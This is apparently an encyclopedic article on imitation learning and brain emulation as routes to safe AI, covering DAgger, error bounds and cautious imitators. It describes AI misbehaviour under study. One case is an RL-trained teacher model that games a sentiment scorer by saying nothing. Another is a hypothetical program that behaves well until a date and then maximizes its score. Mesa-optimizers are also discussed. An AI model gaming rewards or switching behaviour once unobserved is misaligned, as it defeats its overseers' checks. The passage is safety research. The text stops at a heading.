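# Imitating People or Emulating Their Brains as Routes to Safe AI

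## What it means to imitate a person and to emulate one

Human imitation and whole-brain emulation are two proposed ways of building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that takes its behaviour from a human being. To build an imitator, engineers train a system on records of what people did until it acts as a person would. The person whose behaviour it learns from is called the demonstrator. To build a whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, engineers scan a particular person's brain and write software that reproduces its causal workings closely enough to think and act as that person would. Both ideas appeal to people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the more obvious plan of writing down a goal and building a machine to pursue it depends on somebody getting the goal right.

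An imitator copies the relation between a person's situations and actions, such as which reply they give to which message, while an emulation copies the mechanism that produces that relation. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, because a good copy of either sort gives the same reply to a familiar message. But the two may reply differently to messages that nobody has sent before, and an AI system doing important work on a large scale would probably receive many of those.

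### Bob, recorded or scanned

In the forum post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) sketched a plan for making AI safe if engineers build it with roughly present-day methods. In a comment under the post, Edouard Harris restated the dispute that followed using the example of Bob, a clever man whom everyone trusts to want good things for humanity.

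Harris described two versions of a scheme he called overclocking, which means speeding up a weak system that you trust and hoping that it keeps the properties that made you trust it. In the first version, engineers copy Bob's brain into software and run it at a million times its normal speed. If a year remains before somebody else builds a dangerous AI, the software Bob has a million subjective years to work out what to do. In the second version, nobody knows how to copy a brain, so engineers train a model on Bob's actions until it reproduces Bob's "I/O signature", Harris's term for the pattern of outputs that Bob gives to inputs. The model is also software, so they can speed it up in the same way.

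Harris first took the main objection to be that nobody could find a Bob trustworthy enough to put through this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic whose view Harris was trying to state, replied that his complaint was about the imitated Bobs, which would be imperfect and would kill you if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work. He agreed that sufficiently extreme tasks would break even a faithfully simulated Bob, but he expected the schemes under discussion to fail long before that. Hubinger accepted the complaint as an answer to Harris's version but denied that it applied to his own, which called for a model whose objective really is to imitate. He thought a model that merely looks like Bob, with no other guarantee, was not safe to scale up and perhaps not safe to train, because training might have produced a mesa-optimizer, a learned planner with its own objective that happens to yield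 Bob-like behaviour.

An accurate emulation of Bob can go wrong where Bob's own judgement would. An imitator can also go wrong by differing from Bob, and this second problem is harder to see from outside because the engineers check the imitator against the same sort of record they trained it on.

Imitators looked safe because a system that does what a person would do should be about as dangerous as that person. John Wentworth suggested this in the same thread, and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends it against six counterarguments. Emulations looked safe because people cope fairly well with strange conditions and can cooperate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) holds that these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. If so, a copy of the brain should have them too.

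### What an imitator learns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after a history h of observations and actions. Bob has a policy, π_B, although he could not recite it and nobody has written it down. It contains probabilities because Bob does not always do the same thing in the same situation. If he were shown the same clumsy draft on ten different mornings, he might send it back on nine of them.

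The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning, which means supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and human action. Engineers collect pairs (h₁, a₁), (h₂, a₂) and so on from Bob's working life. They take a model with adjustable parameters θ, which defines a policy π_θ, and they adjust θ to make the sum

log π_θ(a₁ | h₁) + log π_θ(a₂ | h₂) + …

as large as possible. In words, they raise the probability that the model gives to what Bob actually did. With unlimited data the sum per example reaches its maximum when π_θ matches π_B at every history that the source of the data can produce. That presumes that some setting of θ does match π_B, an assumption known as realizability, which is convenient in proofs and doubtful for anything as complicated as a person.

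The training distribution is the source of the histories, together with how often each kind occurs. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those the source produces. The sum includes only histories that occur in the data, so it is the same whatever the model would do on any other history. The model's behavior on those other histories depends on which of the many well-fitting settings of θ the training procedure happened to reach. That depends in turn on the model's design and on any tendency of the procedure to prefer simpler solutions.

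The line between requests that are like earlier ones and requests that are unlike them is blurry. Hardly any request repeats an earlier one word for word, and a learner that could handle only exact repeats would be useless. A request should therefore count as unlike earlier ones only if it differs in a way that matters to the answer, and it can be hard to say in advance which differences matter.

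### A familiar request and an unfamiliar one

Suppose Bob is a researcher and the engineers have five years of his correspondence. In much of it, colleagues send him plans for experiments and ask whether to go ahead. Bob approves a plan if it includes a control condition, a comparison run without the treatment under study, and otherwise sends it back. His colleagues are careful too, and they happen to have signed every plan that had controls and no others.

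Suppose Bob receives a new plan on a subject he knows well, with a control condition and two signatures. Bob would approve it, and so would an emulation of him. An imitator that had learned the rule "approve plans with controls" would also approve it, as would one that had learned "approve plans that colleagues have signed". The two rules agree on every case in the record, and testing with more cases from the same office, however many, would not tell them apart.

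The next plan has no control condition and 999 signatures, each from another running copy of Bob. No person has ever received a plan like this. The imitator with the first rule sends it back, and the imitator with the second approves it. The engineers can't tell from five years of perfect agreement with Bob which of the two they have built.

The emulation computes its answer differently. Leaving chance aside, one can describe Bob's brain by its present state s and two functions: F takes the state and the incoming signals to the next state, and G takes the state to an action. Together, these determine Bob's policy. The emulation copies all three and runs them on the new message. The software Bob might find the agreement of 999 copies of himself persuasive, be alarmed that they all missed the same flaw, or want to know who started them. Nobody outside can predict his response, and he may well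 answer badly, since the request is out of distribution for Bob too. But an accurate emulation extrapolates as Bob does, while an imitator extrapolates in whatever way its training produced. Because F includes the changes that experience makes in a brain, an emulation that captured them would also go on learning as Bob does. A cloned policy with fixed parameters lacks this continual learning, which is lasting change in knowledge and skill after the original training has ended.

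The example favours emulation by assuming an accurate scan. Mineault and colleagues warn that pure replication can produce unintended behaviour when it captures physical details incorrectly or when the copy meets different inputs, and they note that even identical twins can lead very different lives. The example also slightly understates what imitation can do. A real imitator would have more than two rules to consider, and a richer record would help it choose among them. If Bob had approved one unsigned plan with a control, for instance, that would have eliminated the rule about signatures. The engineers could also let the system ask Bob to choose the next action himself, which would settle the case at hand and add a new pair to the data. The most efficient way to predict Bob over five years may even be to reproduce something like his reasoning, in which case the imitator would have moved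 some way towards an emulation without a scan. But behavioural cloning does not require this, and an imitator can match the record without having done it.

### Where today's language models stand

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, begin by imitating a great many people rather than a single demonstrator. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how their company, Anthropic, builds them. In the first phase, pretraining, the model is given the opening part of a document and learns to predict what comes next, over an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations. This text also includes the speech of fictional characters and material about earlier AI systems. To continue a document well, the model has to infer what sort of author or character is speaking. Marks and colleagues call these simulated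 characters personas.

A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues mention one from 2021 whose builders placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. That system still only predicted text. Developers now also train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making the replies they prefer more likely and the others less likely. Much of this later phase is reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and trains the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Similarly, OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, that it trained the model on diverse datasets, including public internet text, and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

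Reinforcement learning, the second phase, trains the model to produce answers that score well, whereas pretraining trains it to predict what the author wrote. The score need not depend on anything a person did. Reinforcement learning on its own does not require human examples. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random parameters have reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from a single human game.

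It is unclear how much of the predictor survives later training. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it wrote no poem. It continued the words as if they were a fragment of a data file, much as a pretrained model would. A coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave contrary evidence. In the text, a user said they would give the model an agreeable probability exercise if a coin came up heads and ask it for a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model showed no such preference, so the preference came from later training, even though the model was completing the user's words rather than the assistant's.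 Marks and colleagues do not think observations like these settle how far an assistant's behaviour comes from its simulated character, but they judge the strictest view, that later training only narrows down which author the model is predicting, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

These models are not emulations either. Their architecture is very different from a brain's, and their training resembles neither evolution nor the way a person learns. Some of their mistakes reflect this, as when a system with advanced mathematical skills claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Yet their manner is a good deal like a person's, and Anthropic says that human-like behaviour seems to result from training by default, without developers having to work to instil it. One Claude model that was running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie and would deliver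 the goods in person. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the many human personas that the model draws on. The remark is also a fair example of imitation out of distribution, because the people who ran shops in the training text had bodies and clothes, and the model applied that pattern to itself, where it was false.

Arguments about pure imitation support only limited conclusions about these systems, because their origin is mixed. Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. Even if they are right, their conclusion does not automatically cover a model that began as an imitator and then went through a large amount of reinforcement learning.

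### The ground between

Imitation and emulation are the ends of a range, and several of the proposals that Mineault and colleagues survey fall along it. One is to train an ordinary AI system further on recordings of brain activity, so that its internal representations come to resemble human ones. Another is to train a predictive model on both brain activity and behaviour and give it a simulated body in a virtual environment. This method is imitation, but the model learns to predict brain activity as well as behaviour. Biophysically detailed models, which researchers would build from maps of the brain's wiring and measurements of its activity, are closer to emulation. Software that reproduces some brain mechanisms but not a whole person, such as a model of the visual system, is a partial emulation. Even a whole-brain emulation has to leave out detail below some chosen level.

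Recordings of brain activity help narrow down which rules a person follows. If the engineers had measured Bob's brain while he read those plans, they might have seen that he paid no attention to the signatures, and they could have discarded the second rule. But such recordings also come from situations that Bob was in, and five years of recordings at the office don't include his brain's response to hearing from 999 copies of himself. The argument for a full emulation is that a neuron responds to the signals that reach it by the same rules whatever the message is about, so a situation that is entirely new to Bob may contain little that is new to any one of his neurons. If the engineers have those rules and the connections between the neurons right, the emulation should respond as Bob would even in the strange case. This assumes that small errors in a very large number of parts don't add up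 to a different man.

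## How an imitator's errors grow, and what asking the person again repairs

An imitator that copies Bob almost perfectly can still end up far from where Bob would have been, because its actions affect what it faces next. Suppose it answers Bob's letters and promises a colleague a result by Friday, which Bob would not have done. The colleague writes back to thank it. Five years of Bob's correspondence may contain no exchange like this, since Bob doesn't make rash promises. Training put no constraint on what the imitator does here, so it is more likely to make another mistake, perhaps by reporting progress that nobody has made. The colleague's next message will then be even less like anything in Bob's correspondence.

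People who build imitators call it compounding error when one mistake leads to more. A self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the verge sees the road from an angle that careful drivers never recorded, so it steers a little worse and drifts further. In language models, this is usually called exposure bias. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in a long answer it has to continue its own text.

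### One slip in a thousand steps

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell gave the standard bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take as their starting point. Let a task last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of following policy π. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator reaches. Then

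J(π_θ) ≤ J(π_B) + εT².

One factor of T arises because the imitator can make a mistake at any of T steps, and the other because a mistake can spoil all the steps that remain.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, an imitator that was put back on Bob's track after every step would make one mistake in the whole run on average. The bound allows 1,000 extra mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. Bad cases are milder than the bound allows, but still serious. If each step carried a 0.001 chance of a first slip and nothing could undo a slip, the imitator would spend about 368 of the 1,000 steps off course on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. One slip might make its outputs wrong until the next slip makes them right again. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 mistakes for the same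 numbers. For the bound to allow only one extra mistake, the engineers would need an error rate of one in a million.

### Having Bob label the imitator's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to remove one factor of T. The engineers first train an imitator on Bob's record. They let it run, and Bob marks what he would have done in each state it reached. They add these pairs to the old data, retrain on everything and repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation. In the early rounds Bob can share control, so that a poor imitator doesn't end up in states that a better one would never reach. After the rash promise, Bob would read the grateful reply and write the apology he would send, which would give the next imitator an example of how to recover.

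The bound for DAgger depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if Bob takes over immediately afterwards. After roughly uT rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

J(π_θ) ≤ J(π_B) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. To see why, imagine Bob doing the whole task. Now let the imitator take the first step and Bob the rest, then let it take the first two steps, and so on until it takes them all. Each change adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and there are T changes.

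With u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the figure for the thousand-step task is one extra mistake plus the constant. If Bob would need twenty steps to recover from a mistake, the figure rises to 20. If nobody can repair the mistake, as when a confidential letter goes to the wrong person, u may be as large as T, and the figure returns to 1,000.

However, ε_N may well be larger than ε, because it is the error of the best single policy on the states that the successive imitators reached, and those states may be odder than Bob's own. The theorem also assumes unlimited runs in each round, although Ross and colleagues prove versions for limited runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, cautions that the improved bounds rest on assumptions of this kind and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

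*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares labels on states the teacher reached with labels on states students reached, using a robot task with 511 test scenes. With 26,373 labels, the student scored 66.7% when the labels were on teacher states and 87.8% when they were on student states. With 111,555 labels, it scored 78.8% using teacher states and 90.7% using three rounds of DAgger. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round. This is one task, but the comparison is clean, and it suggests that a modest number of corrections on states the imitator reaches helps more than a much longer record of good behaviour.

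Corrections from a person are harder to get. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constantly switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so the expert has difficulty giving useful corrections. In HG-DAgger, a variant, the expert watches and takes over when the system enters an unsafe state. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead lets the learner finish its run, then sends the expert a batch of only the unfamiliar states. Both methods save the expert's time, but they rely on a person or an algorithm to judge which states need a label.

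Training a language model this way takes less human effort if the teacher is also a model. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and the teacher model supplies targets at each point in the student's text. This is DAgger's idea with a teacher that can be queried repeatedly without fatigue. The method doesn't bring the student any closer to a person than the teacher already is.

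### When a longer task carries no penalty

For more than a decade the εT² bound seemed to show that cloning from a fixed record was inherently worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is partly an artefact of how one measures error in training. They analysed cloning with log loss, the sum of log-probabilities from the previous section. Let n be the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies the learner can represent, and R the largest total reward available in a run. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

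8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps in a demonstration, T, does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 15,300 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of R, whether each lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

This is consistent with the older bound. A per-step error of ε can still lead to a loss of εT², but Foster and colleagues study how much an imitator loses after learning from n whole demonstrations. In their proof, a run counts as wrong if the imitator and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in it. The two go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss directly controls that chance, and a run that goes wrong can lose at most R, so the proof doesn't need to multiply by the length of the task.

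The conditions matter a good deal. Realizability must hold. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise log|Π| grows with T. The total reward must also stay bounded as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the penalty becomes linear, which is still better than quadratic. Foster and colleagues also show that when the demonstrator acts partly at random, as Bob does, and each step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T², which no interactive method avoids in general.

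They tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task of closing nested brackets, where longer sequences need a more complicated expert. In each experiment they ensured realizability by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, which nobody can do when the expert is Bob.

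Interaction can still help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but correcting a mistake at the second step is easy. A learner with only a record of the expert's actions has to master the first action, whereas a DAgger learner can get it wrong and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived.

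Later work has mostly studied what happens when the conditions fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops realizability. Even when some policy in the learner's class comes within a squared distance of ε² of the demonstrator over whole trajectories, minimizing log loss can pick one whose squared distance is of order ε²T. With ε² = 0.001 and T = 1,000, ε²T is 1, which is, up to constants, the largest squared distance possible. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but it is impractical to compute. The paper proves that any objective that adds up losses step by step, including those used in interactive imitation, incurs a factor of order T in the worst case. So asking Bob more often is not by itself enough to prevent this growth when the learner can't represent him.

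*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments that agree with this. In tasks where the learner cannot observe the full state, cloning got much worse as the task lengthened, and DAgger got somewhat worse. Together with the flat results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that a mismatch between learner and expert causes more of the error than a shortage of data does. Bob's letters create the same mismatch because they leave out what he heard in the corridor.

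In physical control, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with T even if the system being steered is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives error growth of 2^T for a policy that uses only the current state, which falls to about (k+1)^(T/k) if the policy predicts k actions at a time or works from older states. With k = 10, the growth per step drops from a factor of 2 to about 1.27. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) finds that for learners that round actions to a fixed set, the rounding error grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is smooth.

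*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers expert feedback that is sometimes wrong. It constructs a case where noisy labels hide a small disagreement at each step, which adds up over the run. Bob might produce such noise if he were tired and labeling a thousand states in an afternoon.

### A learner that never gets a second car

The results so far assume that the learner can restart the task repeatedly from the same distribution of starting points. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out that a driving system would need a new car after every crash to meet this assumption. A salesman writing to a client can't restart the relationship either. The paper presents an imitator designed to work without restarts, even if the world and the demonstrator change over time. Training never formally ends, and the imitator hands control to the demonstrator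 whenever it is uncertain, which happens less and less often.

The imitator starts with a countable collection Π of candidate policies, each with a prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1. Whenever Bob chooses an action, the imitator does a Bayesian update. It multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence about Bob.

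At each step, the imitator ranks the policies by weight and keeps a leading set. A policy belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all policies ranked at or above it, where α is a small number that the engineers choose. For each action a, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any policy in the leading set gives to a, and performs a with that probability. Where the leading policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it makes a query and Bob acts.

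Let w be the prior weight on Bob's true policy, |A| the number of available actions, and θ_t the query probability at step t. Let s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove five main theorems, assuming that Bob's policy is in Π.

1. The expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … over all time is at most s.
2. With probability at least 1 − α/w, Bob's policy is in the leading set at every step. Call this event G.
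3. Let d_t be the sum, over all actions, of the gap between Bob's probability for the action and the probability that the imitator picks it unaided. If α < w, then given G the expected value of d₀³ + d₁³ + d₂³ + … is at most s/(1 − α/w).
4. Suppose α < w, and suppose that neither Bob nor the world reacts to whether Bob or the imitator chose an action. Then, given G, the KL divergence of the first t steps under the imitator from the first t steps under Bob is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).
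5. Under the same fairness condition, let B be any event in the first t steps and p its probability if Bob had acted throughout. The probability that B and G both happen under the imitator is at most t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities over outcomes drawn from the first. Under Theorem 4, the divergence can grow, but more slowly than the number of steps t, so the divergence per step goes to zero. Theorem 5, the safety result, shows that anything sufficiently unlikely to happen with Bob acting remains unlikely with the imitator acting. If Bob would never have done it, the bound on its probability is zero apart from the chance that G fails.

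### Three policies and a strange plan

In the earlier example, Bob receives two plans, an ordinary one with controls and two signatures and a strange one with 999 signatures and no controls. Suppose Π contains only three policies and α = 0.05.

| Policy | Approves an ordinary plan | Approves the strange plan | Prior weight | Weight after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for controls | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.497 |
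| Looks for signatures | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.497 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

At the start, all three policies are in the leading set. For an ordinary plan, the lowest probability of approval is 0.5 and the lowest probability of sending it back is 0.1. These add up to 0.6, so the imitator asks Bob with probability 0.4. Suppose it has asked ten times, and Bob approved nine plans and sent back one. The coin-tosser's weight has fallen to 0.006, below the threshold of 0.05, so the coin-tosser leaves the set. The other two policies agree about ordinary plans, so the imitator stops asking about those plans.

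When the strange plan arrives, the lowest probability of approval is 0.1, from the policy that looks for controls, and the lowest probability of return is also 0.1, from the policy that looks for signatures. The imitator asks Bob with the remaining probability, 0.8. If Bob sends the plan back, the signature policy's weight drops to about 0.10. That is enough to stay in the set, so the imitator has the same 0.8 chance of asking about the next such plan. If Bob sends that one back too, the weight drops to about 0.012 and the signature policy drops out of the set. From then on the imitator handles such plans without asking Bob, approving one in ten, as the controls policy would.

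An imitator that averaged over its policies would have approved the first strange plan with probability 0.5. If the true Bob is the one who looks for controls, the minimum rule lowers this to 0.18, compared with Bob's own 0.1. The imitator approves the plan by its own choice with probability 0.1, and Bob's answer adds another 0.8 × 0.1. In general, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with Bob in charge. These factors multiply over a long life, so the guarantees depend on the queries becoming rare.

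Cohen had earlier proposed a scheme called HSIFAUH, which queries the human when the expected information gain is high enough. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about which policy is right. For the first strange plan it is 0.53 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. After Bob's first refusal it falls to 0.21 bits, because the signature policy now has little weight. The minimum rule still gives a query probability of 0.8. A system that asked only above 0.3 bits would stop asking while there was still a 10% chance that it was wrong about Bob.

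Information gain is a sensible guide to where Bob's time will teach the imitator most. Cohen was considering hierarchies of imitators, and he worried that if the real person only played the manager, the imitators would get no more examples of a subordinate's work, such as making a good spreadsheet. Asking the person where the imitators are uncertain would cover those tasks too. But information gain doesn't measure harm, and an unlikely policy can matter a great deal if it would do something terrible. The minimum rule gives such a policy full weight as long as it stays in the leading set.

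### What the theorems assume

The bounds are very loose. In the three-policy example, w = 0.4, so s = 2 × 8,000 × 72 = 1,152,000, and the first theorem allows more than two million queries at a probability of 0.8. The second guarantees that Bob's policy stays in the leading set with probability at least 0.875. Over 1,000 steps, the fifth gives an informative bound (one below 1) only for events that Bob would cause with probability less than about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰.

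An imitator can do far better than the bounds guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Clients quit when the record of recommendations makes it clear that somebody has misjudged their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times, or roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit. The first theorem's bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the policies start with equal weights. However, the true policy was among the candidates, and the others differed from it in a dozen numbers.

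Realizability is much harder to assume for a real person, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that it is infeasible in many settings. Suppose a plan has controls and two signatures but would injure the volunteers, so Bob would send it back. Both leading policies approve it with probability 0.9 because neither accounts for injury, and since they agree, the imitator doesn't ask Bob. Disagreement among candidates is a good warning when one of them is right, but they won't disagree if they are all wrong in the same way.

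The class can be enormous, for instance every program that runs in linear time, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length, but this makes w tiny. If the shortest program for Bob took 1,000 bits, which is unrealistically short for a person, w would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound on queries would exceed 10¹²⁰⁰. The engineers also don't know w, so they can't be sure α is small enough, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general method for choosing it. They argue informally that a long initial period of watching Bob would help, because each step on which many candidates get him wrong raises the weight of the true one.

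The person also has to be on call. The number of queries can grow without limit even when the sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite. For example, a query probability that fell as t^(−0.4) would satisfy the first theorem and still produce about 6,600 queries in the first million steps. Bob also has to answer immediately, because his reply is the action that the system takes. This becomes a serious obstacle if the system runs much faster than he does. His reply is whatever he would do in that state, so it is only as good as his judgement there.

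The imitator's policy is computable with the linear-time programs, but no machine could go through them all, and nobody has a practical approximation that keeps the guarantees. Other methods in which the imitator asks for help, such as querying the person when several trained networks disagree, are usable today and have produced good results in experiments, but those experiments allow restarts.

### When an optimizer leans on an imitator

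Developers often use an imitator to restrain a model during reinforcement learning. They subtract from the model's score a penalty for straying from the base policy, the predictive model that they started from. The penalty is usually KL(π‖β), where π is the policy in training and β is the base policy. It becomes large when π often does things that are very improbable under β. Developers hope that a flawed score can do only limited damage if the system has to stay close to what a person might do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection fails for a sufficiently advanced system if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator that averages over its candidates.

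Part of the trouble is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training makes KL(Bob‖β) small, so β gives decent probability to whatever Bob does, but β can still give some probability to things Bob never does. If β gives one chance in a thousand to an action Bob never takes, it is still an excellent predictor of Bob, and a policy that copies β exactly incurs no penalty, even though the policy's KL divergence from Bob is infinite.

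The deeper problem arises in new situations. Suppose a program predicts Bob well, and a longer version has an added clause that makes it behave like the original until the first letter dated 2031, then do whatever earns the highest score. Before that letter, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of evidence from Bob's letters can favour one over the other, and a careful Bayesian can't rule the longer one out. If the clause takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and that ratio holds until the date arrives. Δ is small, because "maximize the score" takes few bits to write, however elaborate the resulting behaviour.

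If Δ is 30, the share is about one in a billion, and an imitator acting alone will almost never behave that way. An optimizer can wait for the new situation and then switch to the high-scoring behaviour. The switch adds about 30 bits to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it carries on afterwards. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version. For any simple event that has not yet happened, and any level of expected score below the maximum, there is a policy that beats that level once the event occurs, and the length of a few short programs bounds its KL divergence from the imitator. The bound is the same however long the imitator has watched Bob and however well he behaved. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and they show that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends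 to infinity.

Their experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base version only predicts text. One copy wrote the student's side of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to write the teacher's side by altering the base model's predictions. It earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to have positive sentiment. They gave it a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

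With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half marks. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it learned this behavior only partly. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

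When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average penalty per token fell, which might falsely reassure a developer who looks only at that figure.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an optimizer can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple, un-Bob-like behaviour, which the imitator then helps to continue. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the highest-scoring behaviour is simple because it scores highest, which the theorem requires. They ran three 20-nat experiments and four 10-nat ones, and discarded one 10-nat experiment because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The theorem itself concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. Real networks may consider fewer, which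 would make them less prone to this problem.

To fix this, they propose using the cautious imitator from 2022 as the base policy. Suppose an optimizer earns reward for approvals and wants to approve the strange plan for certain. The KL divergence of that policy from an averaging imitator, which gives approval a probability of 0.5, is 0.69 nats. Its divergence from Bob, who gives approval a probability of 0.1, is 2.30 nats. The cautious imitator's minimum rule also gives 0.1, so the divergence from the cautious imitator is the same 2.30 nats. While Bob's true policy is in the leading set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than Bob does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same limit of Bob, and it cannot take an action that Bob would never take.

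Sometimes the leading policies disagree so much that the constraint rules out every action, and the optimizer must then stop and ask. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept this, and that the constraint would keep a system below its best possible performance. They haven't run experiments with the cautious base policy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to it. Training several networks and taking the minimum of their predictions may be a step towards one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Ten networks trained on the same letters could all have learned to look for signatures, and the minimum of their predictions would then be no more cautious than any one of them.

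## Situations that no person has been in, such as being a copy or running fast

An imitator that asks Bob for help relies on Bob being able to say what he would do. He can for most letters, but a letter may tell the imitator that it is one of a thousand copies, or the imitator may have done six months' work in less than a day of Bob's time. Bob can still type an answer, and the imitator will learn from it, but Bob isn't in the imitator's situation when he answers.

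### A household at a keyboard

In 2019, before he worked out the theorems about the cautious imitator, Cohen asked in an AI safety forum post titled *Just Imitate Humans?* whether computer imitations of people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. To collect the training data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, pictures and video, and record what they typed. They would be happy people who earnestly tried to follow instructions, and they would take turns at the keyboard so that whoever was typing was rested. When the model predicted them well enough, the engineers would stop training it and run it.

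Cohen was hopeful because the imitations could think much faster than a person, and because engineers could make a great many of them. He had in mind jobs such as writing code, monitoring computers and people, phishing, making money and managing other imitations. He was unsure how many imitations it would take. He thought seven billion would be enough, since one could then watch each person, and that further discussion might persuade him that a thousand was enough. He also thought ten might be able to earn the money for more computers to run more imitations.

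The imitations' speed and number would also make their circumstances unlike those of anyone in the house. The programmer Wei Dai, who questioned Cohen at length in the comments, raised this point repeatedly.

### A childhood that nobody recorded

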